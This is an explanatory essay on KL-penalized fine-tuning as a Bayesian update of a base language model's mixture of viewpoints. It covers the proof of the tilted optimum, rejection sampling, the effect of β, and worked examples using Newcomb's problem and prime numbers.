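# KL-Regularized Fine-Tuning as Conditioning: Does Post-Training Select a Viewpoint or Reweight a Mixture?

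## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a document, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a huge collection of books, web pages and other documents well. The result is a base model, whose distribution over texts is written π0. All later training is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

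The people who wrote the pretraining documents disagree with one another, and a base model can continue an essay from either side of most disputes. Suppose that after post-training, the same model gives one side's answer to a disputed question nine times in ten. Has post-training removed the other side for practical purposes, or has it only lowered that side's weight, so that a suitable prompt could bring it back? A user who reads a handful of answers would have trouble telling which has happened.

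### A base model as a mixture of viewpoints

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates the starting point with a hypothetical encyclopedia written by a committee whose members hold different beliefs. A third of them believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes.

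Andreas generated 10,000 such documents of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it who wrote each one. Of the documents the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A documents, it produced A statements 89% of the time. Each document fits some author, but the output as a whole contradicts itself, so Andreas sees no reason to expect a model trained on incompatible authors to encode, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition.

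The general form is a weighted sum:

π0(text) = w1 × p1(text) + w2 × p2(text) + …

Each p is a viewpoint, meaning the distribution of text that writers holding a given position would produce. Each w is the weight of one viewpoint, meaning its share of the mixture, and the weights add up to one.

### Newcomb's problem, at 40 to 60

The running example is Newcomb's problem, a dispute from decision theory. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the million is in the opaque box only if the predictor forecast one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented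 it in 1969.

One-boxers argue that taking one box earns more money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Two-boxers answer that the contents of the opaque box are fixed before anyone chooses, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains. They accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they think the problem simply rewards irrational people.

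Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. Among the 1,071 who knew the problem well enough to answer, 31% chose one box, 39% chose two, and 31% gave some other response, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

Suppose that 40% of the pretraining text that takes a side on Newcomb's problem argues for one-boxing and 60% argues for two-boxing. These figures are fictional and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are close to the survey results (about 44 to 56, ignoring the "other" group), but nobody has counted the real text. If the base model fits this corpus well, it writes a one-boxing essay 40% of the time when asked for an essay on the problem with no hint of what to conclude.

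### What a prompt does to the weights

A hint in the prompt changes the proportions. Suppose the prompt contains a sentence about how rich the one-boxers always end up, and such a sentence is three times as common in one-boxing text as in two-boxing text. Bayes' rule multiplies each viewpoint's weight by the sentence's probability under that viewpoint, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights of 0.4 for one-boxing and 0.6 for two-boxing become proportional to 1.2 and 0.6, or 67% and 33%, so the model will now usually continue as a one-boxer.

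The same step is simpler in log odds, where evidence adds. The log odds of two viewpoints are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights, measured in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The base model starts at ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41 nats, for one-boxing. The sentence adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for a total of 0.69. A second, independent sentence of equal strength would add another 1.10 nats and raise the weight of one-boxing to 86%. Reward will also add in log odds.

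This is one account of in-context learning, a model's adaptation to examples or text in its prompt with no change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" leads a model to "Polish", though nobody trained it to learn from lists. In their theory, each pretraining document comes from a hidden "concept", which plays the part that a viewpoint plays here. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

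p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As the number of examples grows, nearly all the weight shifts to the correct concept. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, the weight on competing components shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as expected if each example adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds.

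These theorems are about idealized text. Real prompts are unusual documents (few people write lists of that kind about Einstein and Gandhi), and the proof by Xie and colleagues requires each example to add more information about the concept than the unusual format takes away. The theorems are still a useful comparison for post-training. A prompt can shift the mixture weights a long way, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next conversation starts again at 40 to 60. Post-training changes the parameters, so its effects carry over to every later conversation.

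### Why the viewpoints are a modelling choice

Every distribution over texts can be decomposed in this way. At one extreme, the whole of π0 is a single component with weight one, and at the other, each possible text is its own component. Both decompositions are mathematically valid, but neither helps much in understanding disagreement.

Many decompositions between the extremes fit equally well. Suppose we consider only the final answer of each essay, and 40% choose one box and 60% choose two. A mixture of a pure one-boxer with weight 0.4 and a pure two-boxer with weight 0.6 produces those figures. So does an equal mixture of two waverers, one who favours one-boxing 70% of the time and another who favours it 10% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

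Longer texts rule out some of the alternatives. If every document answers the question twice and the two answers always agree, the writers are probably not waverers, because waverers decide afresh each time and would contradict themselves in 30% of documents. But even perfect consistency doesn't settle how finely to divide the writers into viewpoints. The one-boxing 40% might share one viewpoint, or they might hold two, with 30% arguing from expected payoffs and 10% arguing only that one-boxers get rich. Some writers also fit neither camp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, although the act of one-boxing is irrational.

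We know the right components of the toy encyclopedia because Andreas put them there. For real corpora, Andreas calls it a simplification to treat text as written by authors with beliefs and goals, since some text has no particular communicative purpose and some comes from automated processes. Calling the parts of a base model "viewpoints" is therefore a choice of description, and it affects how we describe what training does. For example, if training makes the get-rich argument more common among one-boxing essays but leaves the 40/60 split unchanged, someone who counts two kinds of one-boxer will report a change of weights, while someone who counts only one kind will report a change in the one-boxing viewpoint itself.

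### Reward, and the price of moving away

Reward is a number that scores a text. For arithmetic or code, a program can compute it by checking the answer. No program can check whether one-boxing is rational, so any reward for the conclusion itself must come, directly or indirectly, from someone's judgement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of obtaining such a reward. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then ask people to compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley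 (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

If a model were trained only to maximize reward, the optimal model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A learned reward is also imperfect, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on it alone may exploit its errors. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting distribution.

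The charge depends on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first. If π is the trained model, one draws texts from π, computes ln(π(text)/π0(text)) for each, and takes the mean. For a two-way outcome the sum fits on one line. Let training move the model from 40% one-boxing to 80%. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is

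0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335 nats.

The divergence depends on which model the samples come from. Sampling from the base model instead gives 0.382 nats for the same pair of distributions. With samples from the trained model, a trained model that never two-boxes has a divergence of only ln(1/0.4), or 0.916 nats, but the divergence is infinite if the trained model gives any positive probability to a text to which the base model gives exactly zero.

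These sums treat the answer as the whole outcome. They also hold for complete essays if training changes only how often each side appears, not the distribution of essays within each side. If training also changes the distribution of one-boxing essays, the divergence is larger.

The KL penalty is this divergence times a constant β, subtracted from the average reward:

score = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

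Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes β as a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. If a one-boxing essay earns a reward of 1 and a two-boxing essay earns 0, four possible trained models score as follows.

| Share of one-boxing essays | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (base model) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
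| 60% | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.335 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.916 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

At the higher β, the best of the four models is the one that shifts mildly, to one-boxing 60% of the time. When β is a tenth as large, the model that always one-boxes is best. The reward is the same in both columns, so the difference in how one-sided the best model is here comes from β alone.

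In practice, the penalty often measures distance from the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the base model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. The formula works the same way with either. But supervised fine-tuning may have shifted the 40/60 split before reinforcement learning begins, in which case the penalty holds the model near the shifted split.

### Three views

Korbak and colleagues prove that the model with the highest possible score is the base model updated by Bayes' rule, with the reward as evidence. The implications for a model that has learned from both sides are disputed.

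One view is that post-training only reweights the viewpoints. On this view, a model that now one-boxes 80% of the time still contains the two-boxer at 20%, and a prompt with enough evidence can bring the two-boxer back. A second view is that post-training selects a single persona, a character with its own traits and opinions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests this when it describes post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, from among the many that a base model can simulate. The third view is that real training is not conditioning at all, because training runs need not reach the optimum that the theorem describes and because some recent large runs have no explicit KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

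## Why training with a KL penalty amounts to a Bayesian update

All three views start from the same theorem about which model scores highest, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The proof

Take the base model's probability for each text x, multiply it by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the text's reward, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. The new distribution π* is the tilted distribution, and it exists whenever the rewards have an upper limit. Now let π be any trained model at all. Its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is an average over texts drawn from π:

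KL(π ‖ π*) = average of [ln π(x) − ln π*(x)]

Substituting the formula for π* breaks the second logarithm into three pieces:

KL(π ‖ π*) = average of [ln π(x) − ln π0(x) − r(x)/β + ln Z]

The first two terms average to the divergence from the base model, the third averages to E[r]/β (E[r] is the average reward), and ln Z is a constant:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π0) − E[r]/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

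E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the training score. On the right, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1.) So the score reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only when π equals π*. For the Newcomb figures with β = 1, the formula gives a best one-boxing share of 64%, slightly above the 60% share of the highest-scoring of the four models in the earlier table.

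Dymetman (2026) gives the proof in this form in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds a corollary. If a network cannot represent π* exactly, the highest-scoring model it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). A model's score falls below the maximum by β times that divergence, a result that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes as standard.

The theorem is about whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also gives a token-by-token form of the optimum. At each step, the base model's probability for a token is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions after that token, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. An opening word therefore becomes more probable if the base model's completions after it tend to receive high rewards, even though the word has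 no reward of its own. All of this holds separately for each prompt, with its own Z.

### The same distribution by drawing and discarding

We can sample from π* without training by drawing texts from the base model and keeping each text x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The chance of drawing x and then keeping it is π0(x) × exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). Dividing this by the overall chance of keeping a draw gives the share of x among the kept texts. The factor exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every text, so it cancels and leaves π*(x).

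This is Bayes' rule applied to the event that a text x is kept. The prior is π0, the likelihood is the probability of keeping x, and the posterior is the distribution of kept texts.

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. A toy base model answers 27 with probability 0.5, 23 with probability 0.3 and 29 with probability 0.2. The primes 23 and 29 earn a reward of 1, while 27 is 3 × 9 and earns 0. With β = 0.5, the weight exp(reward/β) is e², or about 7.39, for each prime and 1 for 27. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.5, 2.22 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 4.19. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution, which is about 0.12 for 27, 0.53 for 23 and 0.35 for 29.

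Discarding samples gives the same figures. Out of 1,000 draws from the base model, we keep all 300 of the 23s and all 200 of the 29s. We keep each 27 with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, so about 68 of the 500 remain. Of the 568 samples we keep, 12% are 27, 53% are 23 and 35% are 29.

The tilted model scores 0.717, which is the maximum. The base model scores 0.5, and a model that always answers 23 scores 0.398, because its perfect reward comes with a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. The maximum also equals r_max plus β times the logarithm of the share of draws that the discarding procedure keeps. Here, that gives 1 + 0.5 × ln 0.568 = 0.717. The best achievable score is lower when high-reward texts are rarer in the base model.

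This procedure is called rejection sampling, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to a 1951 paper by von Neumann. Many papers also use the name for best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts and returns the one with the highest reward, and can produce a different distribution. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes a method closer to rejection sampling, which draws k texts and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As k grows, the output converges to the tilted distribution.

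Rejection sampling is simple but wasteful. If only one draw in a million is accepted, each usable answer takes about a million attempts, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that low acceptance rates are a particular problem for high-dimensional data. Training does the extra computation once, in advance, and the trained model then produces each answer in a single attempt.

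### What happens as β falls to zero

Lowering β penalizes the wrong answer more heavily. The last column of the table shows the KL divergence of the filtered model (the base model conditioned on passing the test) from the tilted distribution.

| β | 27 | 23 | 29 | Share of draws kept | KL(filtered ‖ tilted), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.684 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.568 | 0.127 |
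| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.589 | 0.393 | 0.509 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.59997 | 0.39998 | 0.50002 | 0.00005 |
| limit at 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the limit, the filter removes every 27 and keeps every prime, so the filtered model produces 23 and 29 in the same three-to-two ratio as the base model.

Dymetman proves the general version for yes-or-no rewards, assuming that the base model gives every text some probability. Write A for the base model's total probability of passing. As β falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model in three increasingly demanding ways. The probability of every single text converges. So does the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It equals

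(1 − A) / (1 − A + A × exp(1/β))

which is simply the probability of failure that remains in the tilted distribution. Finally, the divergence in the table's last column tends to zero, because

KL(filtered ‖ tilted) = ln(1 + ((1 − A)/A) × exp(−1/β))

Kruszewski and colleagues had already established the first two results, and Dymetman believes the third to be new.

The reverse divergence, KL(tilted ‖ filtered), is instead infinite at every β above zero, because the filtered model gives 27 a probability of exactly zero while the tilted model still gives it some. Even at β = 0.1, the toy model answers 27 about once in 22,000 attempts.

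Standard language models give every string a nonzero probability, so KL(π ‖ filtered) is infinite for all of them. A developer therefore can't replace π* with the filtered model in the training objective and minimize the same kind of divergence. The opposite direction, KL(filtered ‖ π), remains finite, so the developer can minimize that instead.

Setting β to exactly zero doesn't work either. The score is then the average reward alone, and a model that always answers 23 earns the same perfect 1 as the filtered model. The penalty breaks this tie, however small β is, in favour of whichever model stays closer to the base. For any model q whose outputs all pass, Dymetman shows that

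KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + ln(1/A)

so the filtered model is the closest of them, at ln(1/A). In the example its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, against 1.20 for always answering 23. All of this assumes a model that can represent any distribution; a real network that cannot may collapse onto a few passing answers when β is small.

### From control theory to language models

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know π* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with temperature in place of β. A companion paper by Dymetman, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results from other fields.

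One of those fields is control theory, which studies how best to steer a noisy system, such as a robot arm. In the mid-2000s, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* described a class of control problems that can be solved by summing over possible paths, with noise playing the role of temperature. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov penalized the controller for the KL divergence between the system's controlled and uncontrolled behaviour, which gives a formula for the optimal control.

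Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, made the link to conditioning explicit. In their account, the best controlled behaviour is the uncontrolled behaviour, reweighted by the exponential of minus the cost and normalized. The uncontrolled behaviour corresponds to the base model in language-model training. In one example, four blocks are stacked in a tower on a ring of four positions, and without control they move at random to neighbouring positions. To plan how to move the whole tower to the opposite side in eight steps, they condition this random process on the tower's start and end positions. The resulting plan moves the first block left or right with equal probability, since both routes are equally good.

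In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended KL control to models that generate sequences. They trained a neural network on existing melodies and kept a fixed copy as the prior. They then trained another copy to maximize a reward for following the rules of music theory, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the prior. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The same method also raised the share of valid molecules produced by a network that writes chemical formulas.

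*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is the standard exposition of the probabilistic reading. Levine gives every step of a task a yes-or-no variable that marks whether the step is optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). Conditioning on "yes" at every step weights the probability of each sequence of events by the exponential of its total reward.

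Levine also points out that plain conditioning misleads when the environment is random, because conditioning on success changes the agent's luck as well as its choices. For example, conditioning on a good outcome makes buying a lottery ticket look wise, because most good outcomes that involve a ticket involve a winning one. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking and modifies the method to avoid it. A model that only writes text doesn't face this problem, since the text after each token is the old text plus that token. For an agent that also receives unpredictable results from a search engine or a customer, the equivalence can't be assumed.

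*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, with a reward learned from human comparisons. The penalty preserved variety and guarded against errors in the reward model. In the style tasks, it also supplied part of the goal. Raters judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

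They also wrote down the tilted distribution and measured how close training came to it. For this test they used a smaller model and a known reward, a classifier's log odds that a product review is positive. They estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the model earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not check this at larger divergences because the estimate needed too many samples.

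### Separating the target from the method

The formula for the optimum was in print by 2019. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues added an argument that the KL penalty turns the task into a different one, with two separable parts. Many people had seen the penalty as a patch that stops reinforcement learning from going wrong.

They call the first part modelling, which means deciding which distribution the finished model should have. One choice is to exponentiate a reward. Another, for an absolute rule such as never writing a curse word, is the filtered model, which gives offending texts probability zero and keeps all others in proportion. The second part is inference, which means sampling from the chosen distribution or something near it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does this by variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of manageable distributions for the one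 closest to an unmanageable target. Rejection sampling does it by discarding unwanted outputs as the model writes them.

The separation helps distinguish failures that need different fixes. If a trained model never defends two-boxing, the reward may have defined a target distribution in which such defenses are very rare, or training may have failed to reach a target that still included them.

The target distribution doesn't depend on the training method, so other methods can aim for it too. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) wanted the effect of reinforcement learning on commercial models whose parameters they could not access. They ran several copies of an agent in parallel and used a small separate model to predict each copy's future reward. At intervals they dropped the unpromising runs and duplicated the promising ones. With enough runs and accurate predictions,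 this procedure samples from the tilted distribution. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, it beat methods that only changed the prompt. With enough computation, it also beat agents trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the conditioning happens earlier, during pretraining. The model learns to imitate internet text conditioned on scores for how acceptable the text is.

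Maximizing reward alone leads to distribution collapse, whereas generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized training. Korbak and colleagues cite this comparison to support their reading, and infer that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

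That inference is a reasonable explanation of why fluency and variety survive, but it doesn't show that anyone should want the tilted distribution. If a question has one best answer, a model that always gives it seems fine, and if users want variety, a developer could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that during RLHF the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian account does not yet explain why, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

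### How far the word "Bayesian" fits

The update follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the evidence is unusual. When a doctor updates on a test result, the likelihood describes how often sick and healthy people test positive, and the doctor could be wrong about those rates. In KL-penalized training, the trainer stipulates the event that a text is "optimal" or "kept", assigns it a probability of exp((r − r_max)/β), and conditions on it without observing it. Levine grants that the choice may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary" and justifies it on the grounds that it yields a natural posterior.

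*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) is more critical of this framing and finds a clear shortcoming in Levine's version. It describes inference as making sense of uncertain data, and reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. When the reward and base model are fixed, the update uses no uncertain data about the world. The tilted distribution may favour one-boxing, but the update adds no information about whether one-boxing is rational beyond what went into the reward.

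Sometimes the likelihood has an independent meaning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, so the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned, in the ordinary sense, on the text being inoffensive.

Rewards learned from human comparisons come close to this. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward model so that the difference between two texts' rewards is the log odds that a rater picks one over the other. At β = 1, the update would multiply the base model's odds between two answers by the rater's odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the rater's odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters had each supplied the same evidence. The trainer therefore sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles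 and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, but did not base these values on a count of raters. They also rescaled the rewards to a standard spread, which changes how much evidence one unit of reward represents.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied how to update on uncertain evidence. In Richard Jeffrey's example, an observer glimpses a cloth by candlelight and becomes 70% confident that it is green. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of "green" to 70% directly and keeps the relative probabilities within "green" and within "not green" unchanged. Judea Pearl's version instead specifies the strength of the evidence, as the ratio of its probability if the cloth is green to its probability if it is not, so the final probability also depends on the observer's prior.

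With a yes-or-no reward, training at a fixed β follows Pearl's rule. At β = 0.5, the evidence favours primes by 7.39 to 1. This raises a base model that answers correctly half the time to 88%, but one that starts at 10% reaches only 45%. Jeffrey's rule with a target of 88% would bring both to 88%. A second round of training at the same β, with the penalty now measured from the result of the first round, raises the model that started at 50% from 88% to 98%, whereas applying Jeffrey's rule again with the same target changes nothing.

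Dymetman recommends choosing the pass rate and calculating β from it, because a 90% pass rate means the same thing for every base model, while the β needed to reach it depends on how often the base model already passes. This amounts to preferring Jeffrey's form. For a 90% target, β is 0.228 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.455 if it passes half the time. A base model already at 90% needs no update, which corresponds to an infinite β.

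A third framework uses a constraint instead of a stipulated event. In 1975, Imre Csiszár studied the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from a starting distribution among those that satisfy a given constraint. Dymetman shows that the tilted distribution is the solution when the constraint fixes the average reward. If the constraint is that every output passes, the solution is the filtered model, which is ordinary conditioning. If the constraint is that 88% of outputs pass, the solution follows Jeffrey's rule. In 1980, P. M. Williams argued that ordinary conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are both special cases of minimizing relative entropy, another name for KL divergence.

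Minimum relative entropy is arguably the better description of what trainers do, since they want more reward and as little other change as possible. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training until the model had moved a chosen distance from the base, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. This makes sense as optimization, but an observer updating on evidence doesn't normally adjust the likelihood until the conclusion has moved far enough. Under any of these descriptions, two texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum, as 23 and 29 stay at three to two for every β.

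## What the update does to a mixture of viewpoints

A viewpoint is a distribution over texts, and those texts usually receive different rewards. To see how the 40/60 split on Newcomb's problem changes, we have to apply the tilt to the whole mixture.

### The formula for the weights

Start from π0(x) = w1 × p1(x) + w2 × p2(x) + … and multiply both sides by exp(r(x)/β). The factor goes inside the sum, so it acts on each viewpoint separately. The products p_i(x) × exp(r(x)/β) no longer sum to one over all texts. They sum to

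Z_i = average of exp(r(x)/β) over texts drawn from viewpoint i

Dividing by Z_i gives a proper distribution again, the tilted version of viewpoint i, written p_i*. Each term of the sum therefore equals w_i × Z_i × p_i*(x), and rescaling the total to one gives

π*(x) = w1* × p1*(x) + w2* × p2*(x) + …

w_i* = w_i × Z_i / (w1 × Z1 + w2 × Z2 + …)

So the optimum is again a mixture, with one component for each original viewpoint. A viewpoint gains weight if its text tends to get high reward, and within each viewpoint the higher-reward text becomes more common.

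The rule for the weights is standard in Bayesian statistics. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, a paper on clinical trials that use outside control groups, gives it as prior weight times marginal likelihood, which is the average probability that a component assigns to the data. Here, exp(r/β) replaces the likelihood and Z_i replaces the marginal likelihood.

Suppose again that the one-boxing 40% consists of 30% who argue from expected payoffs and 10% who argue that one-boxers get rich. Raters like the get-rich argument, so it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with β = 1. If we treat one-boxing as a single viewpoint, its Z is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × e, or 1.43, while two-boxing has a Z of 1. One-boxing rises from 40% to 49% of the mixture, and the get-rich argument rises from 25% to 48% of one-boxing essays. If we split one-boxing into two viewpoints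 instead, the weights go from 30, 10 and 60% to 26, 23 and 51%. The distribution of essays within each viewpoint then stays the same, although every text has the same probability as under the first description.

KL-regularized fine-tuning doesn't change the relative probabilities of texts within a viewpoint if they all get the same reward. Song and Zhu (2026) prove this in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* for outputs that a program sorts into non-overlapping classes. The KL divergence then splits into two parts, one for the change in the classes' shares and one for changes within each class. Changes within a class increase the divergence without increasing the reward, so the optimal model keeps the original distribution within each class.

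### How far a reward can move the odds

In log odds, the formula for two viewpoints is

ln(w1*/w2*) = ln(w1/w2) + ln(Z1/Z2)

Each Z is an average of numbers between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), so it lies in that range too. The reward can therefore move the log odds by at most (r_max − r_min)/β in either direction. It moves them that far only if one viewpoint's text always earns the highest reward and the other's always earns the lowest.

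So no finite reward can bring a weight to zero while β is above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same for single outputs and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and reaches the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is mostly about the word "collapse". If two outputs are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the better one ends up more than 10^43 times as probable. The worse one keeps a positive probability but in practice will never be sampled.

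The bound also covers only one round of training. If the penalty in each new round is relative to the previous round's model, the shifts add up. Song and Zhu show that m rounds at the same β, each reaching its optimum, equal a single round at β/m. They ran eight rounds at β = 0.375, which would equal one round at about 0.047 if every round reached its optimum. For a reward range of 1, the limit on the shift would then rise from 2.7 nats to 21.3.

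### A reward for the conclusion

Suppose every one-boxing essay gets a reward of 1, every two-boxing essay gets 0, and β is 0.1. The log odds for one-boxing then rise by 10 nats, the most the bound allows, from −0.41 to 9.59, and the weight of two-boxing falls from 0.6 to about 0.00007. A user who asks for an essay on Newcomb's problem without hinting at a conclusion would get a two-boxing one about once in 14,700 attempts.

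All text within a viewpoint earns the same reward here, so the update makes two-boxing essays rarer without changing their relative probabilities. A prompt can make them likely again. Suppose each sentence of context adds 2 nats of evidence for two-boxing, meaning that, given the sentences before it, it is about 7.4 times as likely in two-boxing text as in one-boxing text.

| Two-boxing sentences in the prompt | Log odds for one-boxing (nats) | Weight of two-boxing |
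|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.59 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 5.59 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.59 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 17% |
| 5 | −0.41 | 60% |
| 6 | −2.41 | 92% |

Five sentences exactly cancel the effect of the training. Most of the recovery happens in the last two, so someone who stopped after two sentences might well conclude that the two-boxer was gone.

At β = 0.001, the same reward moves the log odds by 1,000 nats. The default weight of two-boxing is then around 10^−434, and restoring the old odds takes 500 such sentences, roughly the length of a long essay. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a known mixture of pretraining sources. The model converged on one source's format when the penalty was 0.001, but kept some output in another source's format when it was 0.01.

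The weight falls exponentially because of the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for the other direction, KL(π0 ‖ π), where the samples come from the base model. That optimum is proportional to π0(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With the Newcomb figures and β = 0.1, two-boxing would keep 5.8% of the weight instead of 0.007%, and at β = 0.001 it would keep 0.06%. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations, including GRPO, may have estimated this other divergence by accident.

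### A reward for style

Now suppose raters don't care about the conclusion at all. They give 1 to essays in a formal style and 0 to the rest, and it happens that 50% of one-boxing essays and 80% of two-boxing essays are formal. The two averages are

Z1 = 0.5 + 0.5 × exp(1/β) for one-boxing

Z2 = 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(1/β) for two-boxing

| β | Weight of one-boxing | Formal share of one-boxing essays | Formal share of two-boxing essays |
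|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 34% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 29% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
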